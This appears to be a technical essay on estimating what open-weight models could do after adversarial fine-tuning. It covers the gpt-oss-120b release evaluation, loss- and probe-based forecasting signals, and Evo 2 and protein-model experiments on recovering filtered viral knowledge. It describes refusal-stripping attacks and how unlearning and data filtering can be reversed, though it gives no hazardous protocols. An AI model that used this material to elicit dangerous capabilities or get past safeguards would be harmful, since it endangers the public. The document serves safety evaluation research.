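OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after tuning with the company's best methods. OpenAI also concluded that release would not add much to the biological capability attackers could already download, because on most tests some existing open model scored close to the tuned model. Both findings contributed to the decision to release.

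In the comparison behind that second answer, the researchers applied the full fine-tuning procedure to gpt-oss but not to DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so the table understates those three models' ceilings. This bias is harmless when judging whether gpt-oss made matters worse, since fine-tuning the other models would only have made gpt-oss look less novel, but it makes the table useless for ranking the models' ceilings. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by its margin over existing models, because a series of small improvements could bring open models to High.

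OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models because it lacked the capacity to tune every one. Although it is one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, it ran this test on only one release candidate, plus a preliminary run on o4-mini. Besides compute, OpenAI needed specialist data, 19 PhD scientists to set the human baseline on ProtocolQA, another 12 for TroubleshootingBench, and outside reviewers. When it later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of fine-tuned versions for classifying content, it relied on a forecast instead of a new test. It reasoned, sensibly enough, that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because no additional biology or cybersecurity data had gone into these versions.

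### Why even the full test undershoots

A test tries some recipes and reports the best score, while the ceiling is the highest score that any recipe within the budget could reach. Apart from measurement noise, which can inflate the best of several runs, the reported score can equal the ceiling or fall below it, and we can't tell which from the result. An attack that takes a model past a danger threshold proves that the ceiling is above that threshold, but a failed attack proves only that the recipes tried didn't work. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Ordinary question-and-answer testing of the released version is even weaker evidence, giving a lower bound on the worst case according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management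 Framework* (2026).

Wallace and colleagues list some of the recipes that the gpt-oss study did not try. Its training sets were small, with many cryptography puzzles but no real undiscovered software flaws. Its tools were simple, although other researchers had got better results by splitting an attack among several cooperating agents. It also did no further pretraining. METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and submitted 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 9. METR thought that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with the six most urgent. But the terms of the review allowed only suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and they excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

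The estimate can also become too low over time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. As those techniques improve and get cheaper, the maximum capability achievable from the same published weights on a fixed dollar budget can keep rising for years after the test.

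Signals are hard to validate because they can only be checked against the best attack that someone has run. If a signal predicts 60% and the attack reaches 50%, the signal may be wrong or the attack may be weak. A signal that agrees perfectly with weak attacks is worse, because it will look excellent in validation and then produce false negatives, forecasting that a model is safe when a better attacker could show otherwise. Comparisons between models are also distorted if the attack suits some models better than others. OpenAI tuned gpt-oss with the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models. The same recipe might fall further short of the best achievable result on another company's model, so a comparison of the two would partly measure how well the recipe suited each. Running several recipes on every model and keeping the best result reduces this problem but multiplies the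 cost.

### Four different forecasts

People who say a signal "predicts" fine-tuned capability may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The least demanding forecast is a ranking of which models would end up most capable after the same attack. To test it, a researcher attacks a set of models on equal budgets and checks whether the signal ranks them correctly. A high correlation across models is good evidence, provided that the models are close enough in ability for the order to be in doubt, since any sensible measure will rank a giant model above a tiny one. A reliable ranking helps decide which model should get the expensive test.

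A high correlation doesn't show that a signal's forecasts are accurate. Suppose a signal forecasts 20%, 30% and 40% for three hypothetical models, and fine-tuning brings them to 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is perfect, but every forecast is 30 points too low. If the danger threshold were 45%, all three forecasts would fall below it even though all three models cross it after fine-tuning.

Predicting a score requires a formula that converts the signal into percentage points. The formula's error must be measured at a stated budget, on models that were not used to fit it. In the gpt-oss results, once the refusals were gone, the rest of the attack moved the biology scores by 2 to 9 points, so a signal with a typical error of ten points would have done no better there than assuming no change.

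A release decision often depends on whether fine-tuning takes a model across a threshold, so a forecast's accuracy matters only near that threshold. Outsiders can check the forecast only if the threshold is public. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High, but OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not disclose, and that it decides by a holistic process. The undisclosed details matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Validation also needs models that do cross the threshold, and gpt-oss-120b is a single case of one that apparently did not. Even ten crossings, all correctly forecast, would be weak evidence, because a signal that misses 26% of dangerous models still has about a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten.

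The last kind of forecast estimates how much data, compute or skill it would take to reach the threshold. This requires scoring the same model at several levels of the resource and fitting a curve through the scores. Wallace and colleagues did a small version of this for repeated attempts, with no extra training. They modelled the chance of solving a hacking challenge at least once in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the success rate of one attempt and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent; the smaller it is, the less each retry adds. Their fit implied 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but would be conspicuous against a live system.

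A modest error in the fitted value of α changes estimates like this many times over. If p is 20%, an invented value, the formula gives 7 attempts to reach 75% when α is 1, about 39 when α is 0.5, and about 440 when α is 0.3. Measuring the curve for fine-tuning takes more work than measuring it for retries, because each point requires another attack.

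## Loss on held-out text from the hazardous domain

The easiest signal to measure is how well the unmodified model predicts text about the hazardous subject. The evaluator runs the model over virology papers or write-ups of software exploits, records the probability it assigns to each actual next token, and averages the results. The evaluator doesn't have to change the weights or grade any answers. Refusals don't interfere because the model isn't responding to a request.

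### Measuring the loss

For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N, the average token loss is

L = −(1/N) × the sum over i of ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is exp(L). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing evenly among eight candidates each time. Lower is better. The same formula works for Evo 2, a model of DNA, with nucleotides in place of words.

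The text must be new to the model, because a model can get a low loss on a memorised page without understanding it. One option is to use recent documents. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) tested 19 open-weight reasoning models only on text newer than all of their knowledge cutoffs. Unpublished lab procedures like those in TroubleshootingBench would also work. Recent papers still repeat old boilerplate, so a developer with access to the pretraining data should also search it for long passages that match the test text.

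Comparisons between models also have to account for the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 300 on the same passage, but one tokenizer cuts it into 120 tokens and the other into 150. The losses per token are 2.5 and 2.0, and the perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4, although the models predicted the passage equally well. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's perplexity per token look lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or bytes removes most of the problem, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) proposes a normalisation for the same purpose.

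The evaluator should also measure loss on general text, because a model with low loss on the hazardous domain may simply have low loss on everything. If a model matches its peers on news and fiction but does worse on virology, it probably saw less virology in training. General text can't replace the domain text, however. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested compressed language models on financial tasks and found that perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification but not for questions involving numbers. One method preserved much of the models' classification ability while their numerical performance largely collapsed, and a single perplexity figure can't show that difference.

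Loss is best measured on the base model, where one exists, because training on dialogues moves a model away from the style of ordinary documents. This can raise its loss on a research paper without removing any knowledge. High loss can have other superficial causes. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

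Small errors in measuring loss matter a great deal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. In the more than three years after GPT-3.5, loss on that code fell by less than 0.1 in total. A tokenizer mismatch or a few memorised files could produce a difference of that size.

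### Why low loss might mean a head start

A model needs information about the cells in the dish to predict the number after "incubate at". Low loss on methods sections is therefore some evidence that the model has already learned the relevant facts, in which case fine-tuning mostly has to elicit them. A model with high loss would also have to learn the facts, which takes more data and compute, so having learned them already should matter most to an attacker on a small budget.

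Much of the loss on a scientific paper comes from vocabulary, phrasing, citation formats and the order in which authors present things, rather than the science. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that a simple comparison of word frequencies between a pretraining corpus and a benchmark predicts how well models trained on that corpus will score. If exposure to the right words improves both a model's loss and its benchmark scores, loss could look like a good predictor of WMDP scores and still reveal little about whether the model can debug a failed experiment.

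### Converting loss into compute

A loss of 2.1 on virology text means little on its own. To make it interpretable, an evaluator can ask how much ordinary pretraining would produce the same loss. This takes a reference family, a set of models trained by one recipe on one unfiltered corpus with different amounts of compute. Their losses on the domain text usually lie close to a curve of the form

L = E + A·C^(−a),

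where C is pretraining compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and a are constants fitted to the family. Subtracting E leaves the excess loss, L − E = A·C^(−a), which rearranges to

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/a).

Applying this to the tested model and to a reference model, and dividing one result by the other, cancels A:

C_tested / C_ref = ((L_ref − E) / (L_tested − E))^(1/a).

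In an invented case, E is 1.5, the reference model's loss is 2.0, the tested model's loss is 2.1 and a is 0.1. The excess losses are 0.5 and 0.6, so the tested model's excess loss is 1.2 times the reference model's. Raising 1/1.2 to the power 1/a, which is 10, gives 0.16. The tested model therefore predicts virology text about as well as a reference run with 16% of the compute. Researchers who filter hazardous tokens out of pretraining data use this kind of conversion to express the effect of filtering as an equivalent reduction in compute.

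The tenth power also magnifies errors. E is an extrapolation to infinite compute, so nobody observes it directly. If E were 1.7, the same two losses would give 6% instead of 16%, and if it were 1.0, they would give 39%. The estimate therefore needs a wide uncertainty range.

Differences in training corpus also make loss harder to compare between models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on corpora from different years and decided that they could not compare them by loss on one fixed data set, so they used benchmark scores. In their small-scale experiments, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The meaning of "16% of the reference compute" therefore depends heavily on the recipe and data used to train the reference models. A model trained on an unusual amount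 of virology might also match a much larger general model's loss on virology text while reasoning far less well.

Even when converted perfectly, loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Using it to forecast the result of a fine-tuning attack also requires assuming that models with equal loss improve equally when fine-tuned.

### Fifty models of the same size

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity can rank models of the same size by their results after fine-tuning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. Thirty-five variants paired each of seven training objectives with each of five learning rates. The other 15 changed the mix of sources, the length of the documents or the labels attached to them.

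The team then fine-tuned all 50 variants on three groups of harmless tasks: commonsense reasoning, questions accompanied by retrieved documents, and trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, the team checked whether a signal measured before fine-tuning correctly identified the variant that scored higher afterwards, which guessing would do half the time.

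They measured ordinary perplexity on the Pile, a broad public collection of text. They also measured span-corruption perplexity, which shows how well a model fills in short hidden stretches of a passage, and few-shot scores, the results on the tasks with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each signal ranked correctly.

| Signal | Commonsense | Retrieved documents | From memory |
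|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot score, retrieved documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| All five, simple combination | 62.2 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| All five, learned combination | 75.3 | 72.7 | 75.3 |

Ordinary perplexity predicted worse than chance. The variant with the worse perplexity did better after fine-tuning in almost two-thirds of comparisons. The few-shot results also suggest that a signal can closely resemble the target task and still predict it poorly. Surprisingly, few-shot scores on the trivia questions failed to predict fine-tuned results on those same questions, while scores on questions with retrieved documents predicted results for all three groups fairly well.

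For the learned combination, Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs drawn from 60% of the variants and tested it on pairs from the other 40%, repeating this with 20 random splits. On the same splits, the best few-shot score ranked 68.7%, 72.4% and 68.3% of pairs correctly on the three task groups, so the classifier gained a lot on two groups and almost nothing on the third. They suspect that the classifier used ordinary perplexity by learning that the relationship was the reverse of the expected one. A classifier trained on one task group still ranked 71% to 73% of pairs correctly on the other groups. Such transfer would be useful in a hazardous domain, where an evaluator might train the classifier on harmless tasks, but the study did not test transfer between tasks that different.

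Accuracy depended strongly on how much the two variants' scores differed after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs into fifths by this difference. The best few-shot score and the learned combination were both right near 50% of the time in the fifth with the smallest differences, and about 90% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Ordinary perplexity got less accurate as the difference grew, even though those pairs should have been easier. The learned combination was more useful for making a shortlist, since the best variant was always among its top seven or eight.

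### Why perplexity pointed the wrong way

Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of training objectives. Ordinary perplexity measures left-to-right prediction. Some variants were instead given extra training on filling in gaps, which makes a model worse at left-to-right prediction but seems to help with later fine-tuning. The variant with the worst ordinary perplexity, 3.27, trained only on filling gaps and had the best fine-tuned commonsense score, about 75. A variant trained on next-token prediction had a perplexity of 2.53 and scored about 70. Most models that an attacker would download learned by next-token prediction, so a difference in objectives would rarely mislead an evaluator this badly.

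Differences in training objective can't explain all of this. Zeng and colleagues published results for every variant, including sets that share an objective and differ only in learning rate. In the set trained to continue a given prefix, going from the lowest to the highest learning rate worsened perplexity from 2.54 to 2.62 but raised the commonsense score from 70.0 to 73.5. The ordinary next-token set showed the same pattern, but its commonsense score rose by only about a point.

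Later experiments found similar reversals without changing the objective. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this lowers the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models pretrained with little or no learning rate reduction often did as well or better after fine-tuning, despite their higher loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. One version of the small open model OLMo-2-1B reached a loss of 2.6088, but versions with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064 reasoned noticeably better after fine-tuning. The choice of optimiser can also produce a reversal. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), the newer optimiser Muon reached a lower loss than the widely used AdamW at every data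 budget, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining data the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning.

More pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The longer-trained version was better on every task before fine-tuning but up to 3% worse at following instructions afterwards. However, models fine-tuned to handle images continued to benefit from longer pretraining.

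Models with similar losses can generalise differently after fine-tuning through chance alone. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. The researchers fine-tuned each model and tested it on cases unlike its fine-tuning examples. Among runs whose losses lay within 5% of one another, accuracy on those cases varied 7.2-fold. Lower loss went with better results, but the correlation was only −0.41. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included just two of the 15 that generalised well, about as many as a random choice of 27 runs would include.

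These experiments used small models and harmless tasks, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. I would discount Zeng and colleagues' figure of 33% to 38% as an estimate for ordinary models, because their design made a reversal likely. The seed experiment suggests a weak relationship in the expected direction. Either way, loss seems a poor way to choose between models of similar size and quality.

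None of this tests the proposed signal directly. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on general text, and loss on virology text might predict virology results better than loss on the Pile predicted trivia scores. The closest work in subject matter, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), studies models of chemical data. It warns that lower pretraining loss need not mean a model has learned anything useful for the later task, especially when the two kinds of data differ a lot. Using text from the right domain should narrow that difference, but research papers are still very different from troubleshooting sessions.

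### Loss across models of different sizes

Loss has a much better record as a predictor when the models differ in size. Zeng and colleagues review earlier scaling studies, which found that larger models have lower perplexity and generally do better both with prompts and after fine-tuning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

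Ivanov studied 19 models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. A linear regression on each base model's loss and the finished model's release date explained 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. The main result changed little whether loss was measured on code, web pages or a miscellaneous mix of text. Developers had trained the finished models further, so this is evidence about performance after tuning, but general ability is very different from skill at a specific hazardous task.

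These results are consistent with those at fixed size. Extra compute lowers loss and improves almost every capability, so loss and capability are correlated across a wide range of models. Models of one size differ much less in compute, so their differences in loss come mostly from optimisers, schedules and luck. An evaluator can therefore learn something from loss when comparing a new release with a model a tenth of its size. But the developer of gpt-oss-120b wanted to compare it with Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which had similar scores on several tests, and a difference in loss between such similar models would be weak evidence.

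Ivanov's formula also depends on release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved (13.3 points a year). Post-training kept improving, so developers got more out of base models of the same quality. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Attackers can use new training methods too, so a formula that converts loss into a fine-tuned score and was fitted to last year's attacks will probably underestimate the scores from this year's, which leads to false negatives.

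### The few tokens that matter

Averaging loss over tokens can also hide differences on the few tokens that matter most. In a lab procedure of 1,000 tokens, five might state the temperatures and concentrations that decide whether it works. One model might give each of those five a probability of 0.5, and another 0.05. If they predict the other 995 tokens equally well, the second model's average loss is higher by only 5 × ln 10 / 1,000, or about 0.012 nats per token. If the second model is slightly better on those 995 tokens, it can have the lower average loss even though it is much worse at predicting the critical five.

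Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model that always ranks the correct token first, but gives it a probability of only 0.6, has a perplexity of 1.67. Suppose a second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth gives it 0.3 and gives a wrong token a higher probability. The second model makes more mistakes, but its perplexity is only 1.14. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing by perplexity need not select the more accurate model. It also proves that if a Transformer (the standard design for language models) of the kind it studies predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that the model predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity.

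One remedy is to score only the tokens that carry the content. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does this with pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal words, and checks whether those words account for the difference in perplexity. An evaluator could do the same with a correct protocol and a copy containing one wrong step. Someone with lab experience would have to choose the steps, so the signal would take more work to produce, but it would measure something much closer to what ProtocolQA tests.

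Another approach is to keep all the token losses and let a second model find the useful ones. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, compared this with the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy on each task:

accuracy = b + h / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the floor, h is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint and k sets its steepness. Their alternative is a small neural network that takes the probabilities a language model gave to each of 256,000 tokens, along with the model's task accuracy at earlier points in pretraining, and forecasts its accuracy later in the same run. The team trained the network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to a billion parameters, then tested it on new runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

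Given the first fifth of a run, the network forecast accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish ahead 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve. The ranges it gave with its forecasts were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%.

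A version of the network given only the earlier accuracy scores achieved about 90% of that reduction in error. Adding token losses supplied the remaining 10%, while adding average loss gave no improvement over the accuracy scores alone. Averaging therefore discards useful information, but on these tasks a few direct measurements of accuracy improved predictions far more than any form of loss.

The method would need changes before it could forecast the result of a fine-tuning attack. Hu and colleagues predicted the effect of more pretraining and did not fine-tune the models. They tested only classification tasks, which exclude writing an exploit or explaining why an experiment failed. The method also requires a history of scores, which a developer has from its own checkpoints but someone who downloads the finished weights usually does not. The closest equivalent for fine-tuning would be scores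 from the first steps of the fine-tuning run, which can't be collected without starting the attack.

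## Linear probes on internal representations

Loss depends only on a model's final output, but each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which can contain information that never affects the output. A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier that an evaluator trains to predict some fact from the activations. The model's weights don't change, and the model doesn't have to write anything, so refusals don't interfere and it generates no hazardous text.

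### Fitting a probe

The evaluator starts with items that have known answers, such as mutations with measured effects or exam questions with a key. They run the unmodified model over each item and save the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Write hᵢ for the saved activations of item i and yᵢ for its answer. If the answer is a number, the probe's prediction is

ŷᵢ = w·hᵢ + b,

where the weights w and the constant b minimise

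λ‖w‖² + the sum over i of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)².

The λ term is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. If the activations and answers have mean zero, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where hᵢ is row i of the matrix H. If the answer is a category, the evaluator uses logistic regression instead, which gives category k the probability

P(k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / the sum over all j of exp(w_j·h + b_j).

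For a four-option quiz such as WMDP, k runs from 1 to 4. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) fits a probe of this kind on half of the WMDP questions and tests it on the other half, but the probe takes the model's final output scores as inputs rather than a hidden layer.

The number of activations makes overfitting a constant danger. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 of them per token at each layer, and a linear map with 4,000 free weights can fit 37 examples perfectly even if the answers are random. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) therefore combines a penalty with early stopping. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, first compress the activations to 16 numbers,

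z_k = v_k·(h − μ) / σ_k, for k = 1 to 16,

where μ is the mean activation vector, v_k is the k-th direction of greatest variation and σ_k is the spread along it.

The evaluator also has to choose a layer. The usual method is to fit a probe at every layer, compare the probes on validation items, and test only the best one on items not used to fit or choose it. Mehri and Schütze do this with nested cross-validation. They divide the training items into ten parts and hold out each in turn. They choose the layer using a five-way split of the other nine parts, then use the probe at that layer to predict the held-out part. This makes good use of a small data set because every item gets a prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on it.

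### Controls

A probe can score well even if the model has learned nothing relevant, because the probe learns from the labels. One control is to fit the same probe to an unrelated model with no training in the domain. The probe's score on that model must come from surface features of the items. This effect can be large. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* (2023) recounts experiments in which probes on random representations did almost as well as probes on pretrained ones.

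Another control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The resulting scores show how well a probe can do by chance. Repeating the layer choice matters because keeping the best of 32 layers raises the score expected by chance.

The evaluator should also hold out a whole topic, for instance by training the probe on some families of organisms and testing it on another. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which studies probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty, found that the probes performed clearly worse on new data sets, and especially on new tasks. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that might instead be recognising individual words. A probe for a dangerous trait might likewise be recognising close relatives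 of its training examples.

### BioRiskEval

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) provides the main comparison of probes with fine-tuning in a hazardous domain. Its framework, BioRiskEval, tests models of biological sequences on viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model. Evo 2's developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. They had taken the model's poor predictions about these viruses as a sign that the exclusion worked.

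The team first checked how quickly fine-tuning could lower perplexity on the missing viruses. They trained Evo 2 on most species of a viral genus and tested it on a held-out species. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on an H100 chip, perplexity on that species fell to the level of harmless sequences from the original training data. Transfer to a held-out genus was much harder. In one viral family, 1,000 steps cut perplexity by about 20% but left it above that level, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

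The second test measures how well a model ranks 156,178 mutations from 16 laboratory data sets by their effects. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the laboratory ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ranking mutations by the probability that the unmodified Evo 2 assigned to each mutated sequence produced an average correlation of 0.034. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on viral sequences, which took 28.9 H100-hours, the average was 0.164. This approached the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose training data included these viruses.

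Wei and colleagues trained a single probe on the 14 data sets with at least 500 mutations. They took 400 mutations from each for training and 100 for validation (5,600 and 1,400 in total), and tested on the remaining 148,505. An appendix passage gives a different split, with 7,384 training and 1,868 test items. The probe reached 0.159 on the untouched model when they chose the layer by validation correlation and 0.151 when they chose it by training error. The unrelated model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with the same number of layers and activations but no training on DNA sequences.

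The third test used 369 records of influenza A virulence. The team trained probes on 37 records and tested them on the other 332. Predictions from the best layer of the unmodified model had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the measured values (Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line). The Llama scores in the table are calculated from the paper's statements that Evo 2 did 52.8% better on mutations and 77% better on virulence.

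| Measurement | Untouched Evo 2 | Fine-tuned Evo 2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, from sequence probability | 0.034 | 0.164 | not applicable |
| Mutation effects, from a probe | 0.151 to 0.159 | almost unchanged | about 0.10 |
| Virulence, from a probe | 0.46 | about 5% higher | about 0.26 |

The virulence test used 93,844 influenza sequences for fine-tuning. Perplexity dropped sharply in the first 100 steps, but the best probe result had risen by only about 5% after 200 steps. Wei and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be a poor proxy for the information about virulence in the activations.

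Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a mismatch in the other direction. They fine-tuned the same model on 110 viral genomes, and median perplexity on 12 other genomes fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. A control tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, which was not significantly different from 3.55. Yet the unmodified model and the control performed at chance when sorting an unseen virus's mutations into two classes, while the model tuned on the 110 genomes scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was still a weak result, since a specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues doubt that perplexity suits this purpose, because a misuser can tolerate many failures and a model with poor average perplexity might occasionally produce something dangerous.

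### What the Evo 2 numbers can support

On mutation effects, the probe's score before fine-tuning (0.159) is close to the probability ranking's score after the attack (0.164), but this is probably a coincidence. The scores come from different test sets, one with 16 data sets and the other with 14. The probability ranking also uses no labels, whereas the probe learned from 5,600 laboratory measurements. And the fine-tuned score was still rising when the team stopped at 2,000 steps, so 0.164 depends on when they stopped. The choice of data can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the probability ranking also started low and rose with fine-tuning on the probe's own test set.

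The Llama control deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Llama, a text model with no training on DNA sequences, reached about two thirds of Evo 2's probe score on mutations and more than half of its score on virulence. Most of the probes' performance may therefore come from simple patterns in the sequences combined with the labels. Evo 2 still has an advantage, but it is smaller than 0.159.

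The test of generalisation was also lenient. The probe was trained on 400 examples from each data set in the mutation test, so the test contained no unfamiliar virus. Wei and colleagues average the absolute values of the correlations, so a reversed ranking would count as skill. Even taken at face value, a rank correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks, and the team says the model's abilities are too limited to exploit easily.

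The virulence result looks better but has weaker support. The 0.46 correlation is the highest across layers on the test data, with no separate validation set for choosing the layer. With 332 test records, the sampling error of such a correlation is about 0.04, not counting variation from the choice of 37 training records. A 5% gain from fine-tuning is about 0.02, so this experiment couldn't distinguish a small gain from none. Related strains probably have similar virulence, so the probe may have been detecting relatedness. Wei and colleagues reply to a similar concern by pointing out that they predict a continuous quantity from whole genomes, but related strains can have similar values of a continuous quantity too. Holding out whole lineages would have addressed the concern better.

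The study also lacks an Evo 2 trained on the full data, so nobody can tell how much the missing viruses lowered the probe scores. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained matched pairs with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and fitted linear probes to predict which distant parts of a protein touch. Filtering lowered the probes' precision on viral proteins by 1.6 points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion. At the largest size, it also lowered the correlation for mutation effects, measured without a probe, by 0.124. The activations evidently kept a good deal of structural information that also applies to viral proteins. But the probes and the mutation test measure different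 abilities, and the study does not show that a small drop in probe precision predicts easy recovery of mutation-effect prediction.

### Information that the model does not use

The main objection to probes is that they show what can be extracted from a model's activations, which may differ from what the model can do with them. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with pairs of models, one trained on a task that required a certain linguistic property, such as verb tense, and the other on a version of the task that didn't. Probes for the property did about equally well on both models.

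*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a probe would score 100% on a model that performs at chance. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always picks answer 0 and is right half the time. But a probe that reads the second score can determine Z with certainty.

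For forecasting an attack, though, this example almost supports the use of probes. An attacker could correct that model by adding 1.5 to the second score. Fine-tuning changes how later layers use information from earlier layers, so an attacker may be able to use information that the unmodified model doesn't. Unlearned models, whose developers have tried to remove certain knowledge after training, offer some evidence of this. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) recovered supposedly removed content from their hidden layers, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that two such models that scored near chance on WMDP regained 27 and 28 points after relearning. Researchers also look for hidden knowledge with Fisher-information measures, which estimate how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes in its weights.

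In a more direct test, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measured mutation effects in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. Neither stage of training used viral data, so fine-tuning must have taught the model to apply what it had learned from non-viral data. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter still made a difference.

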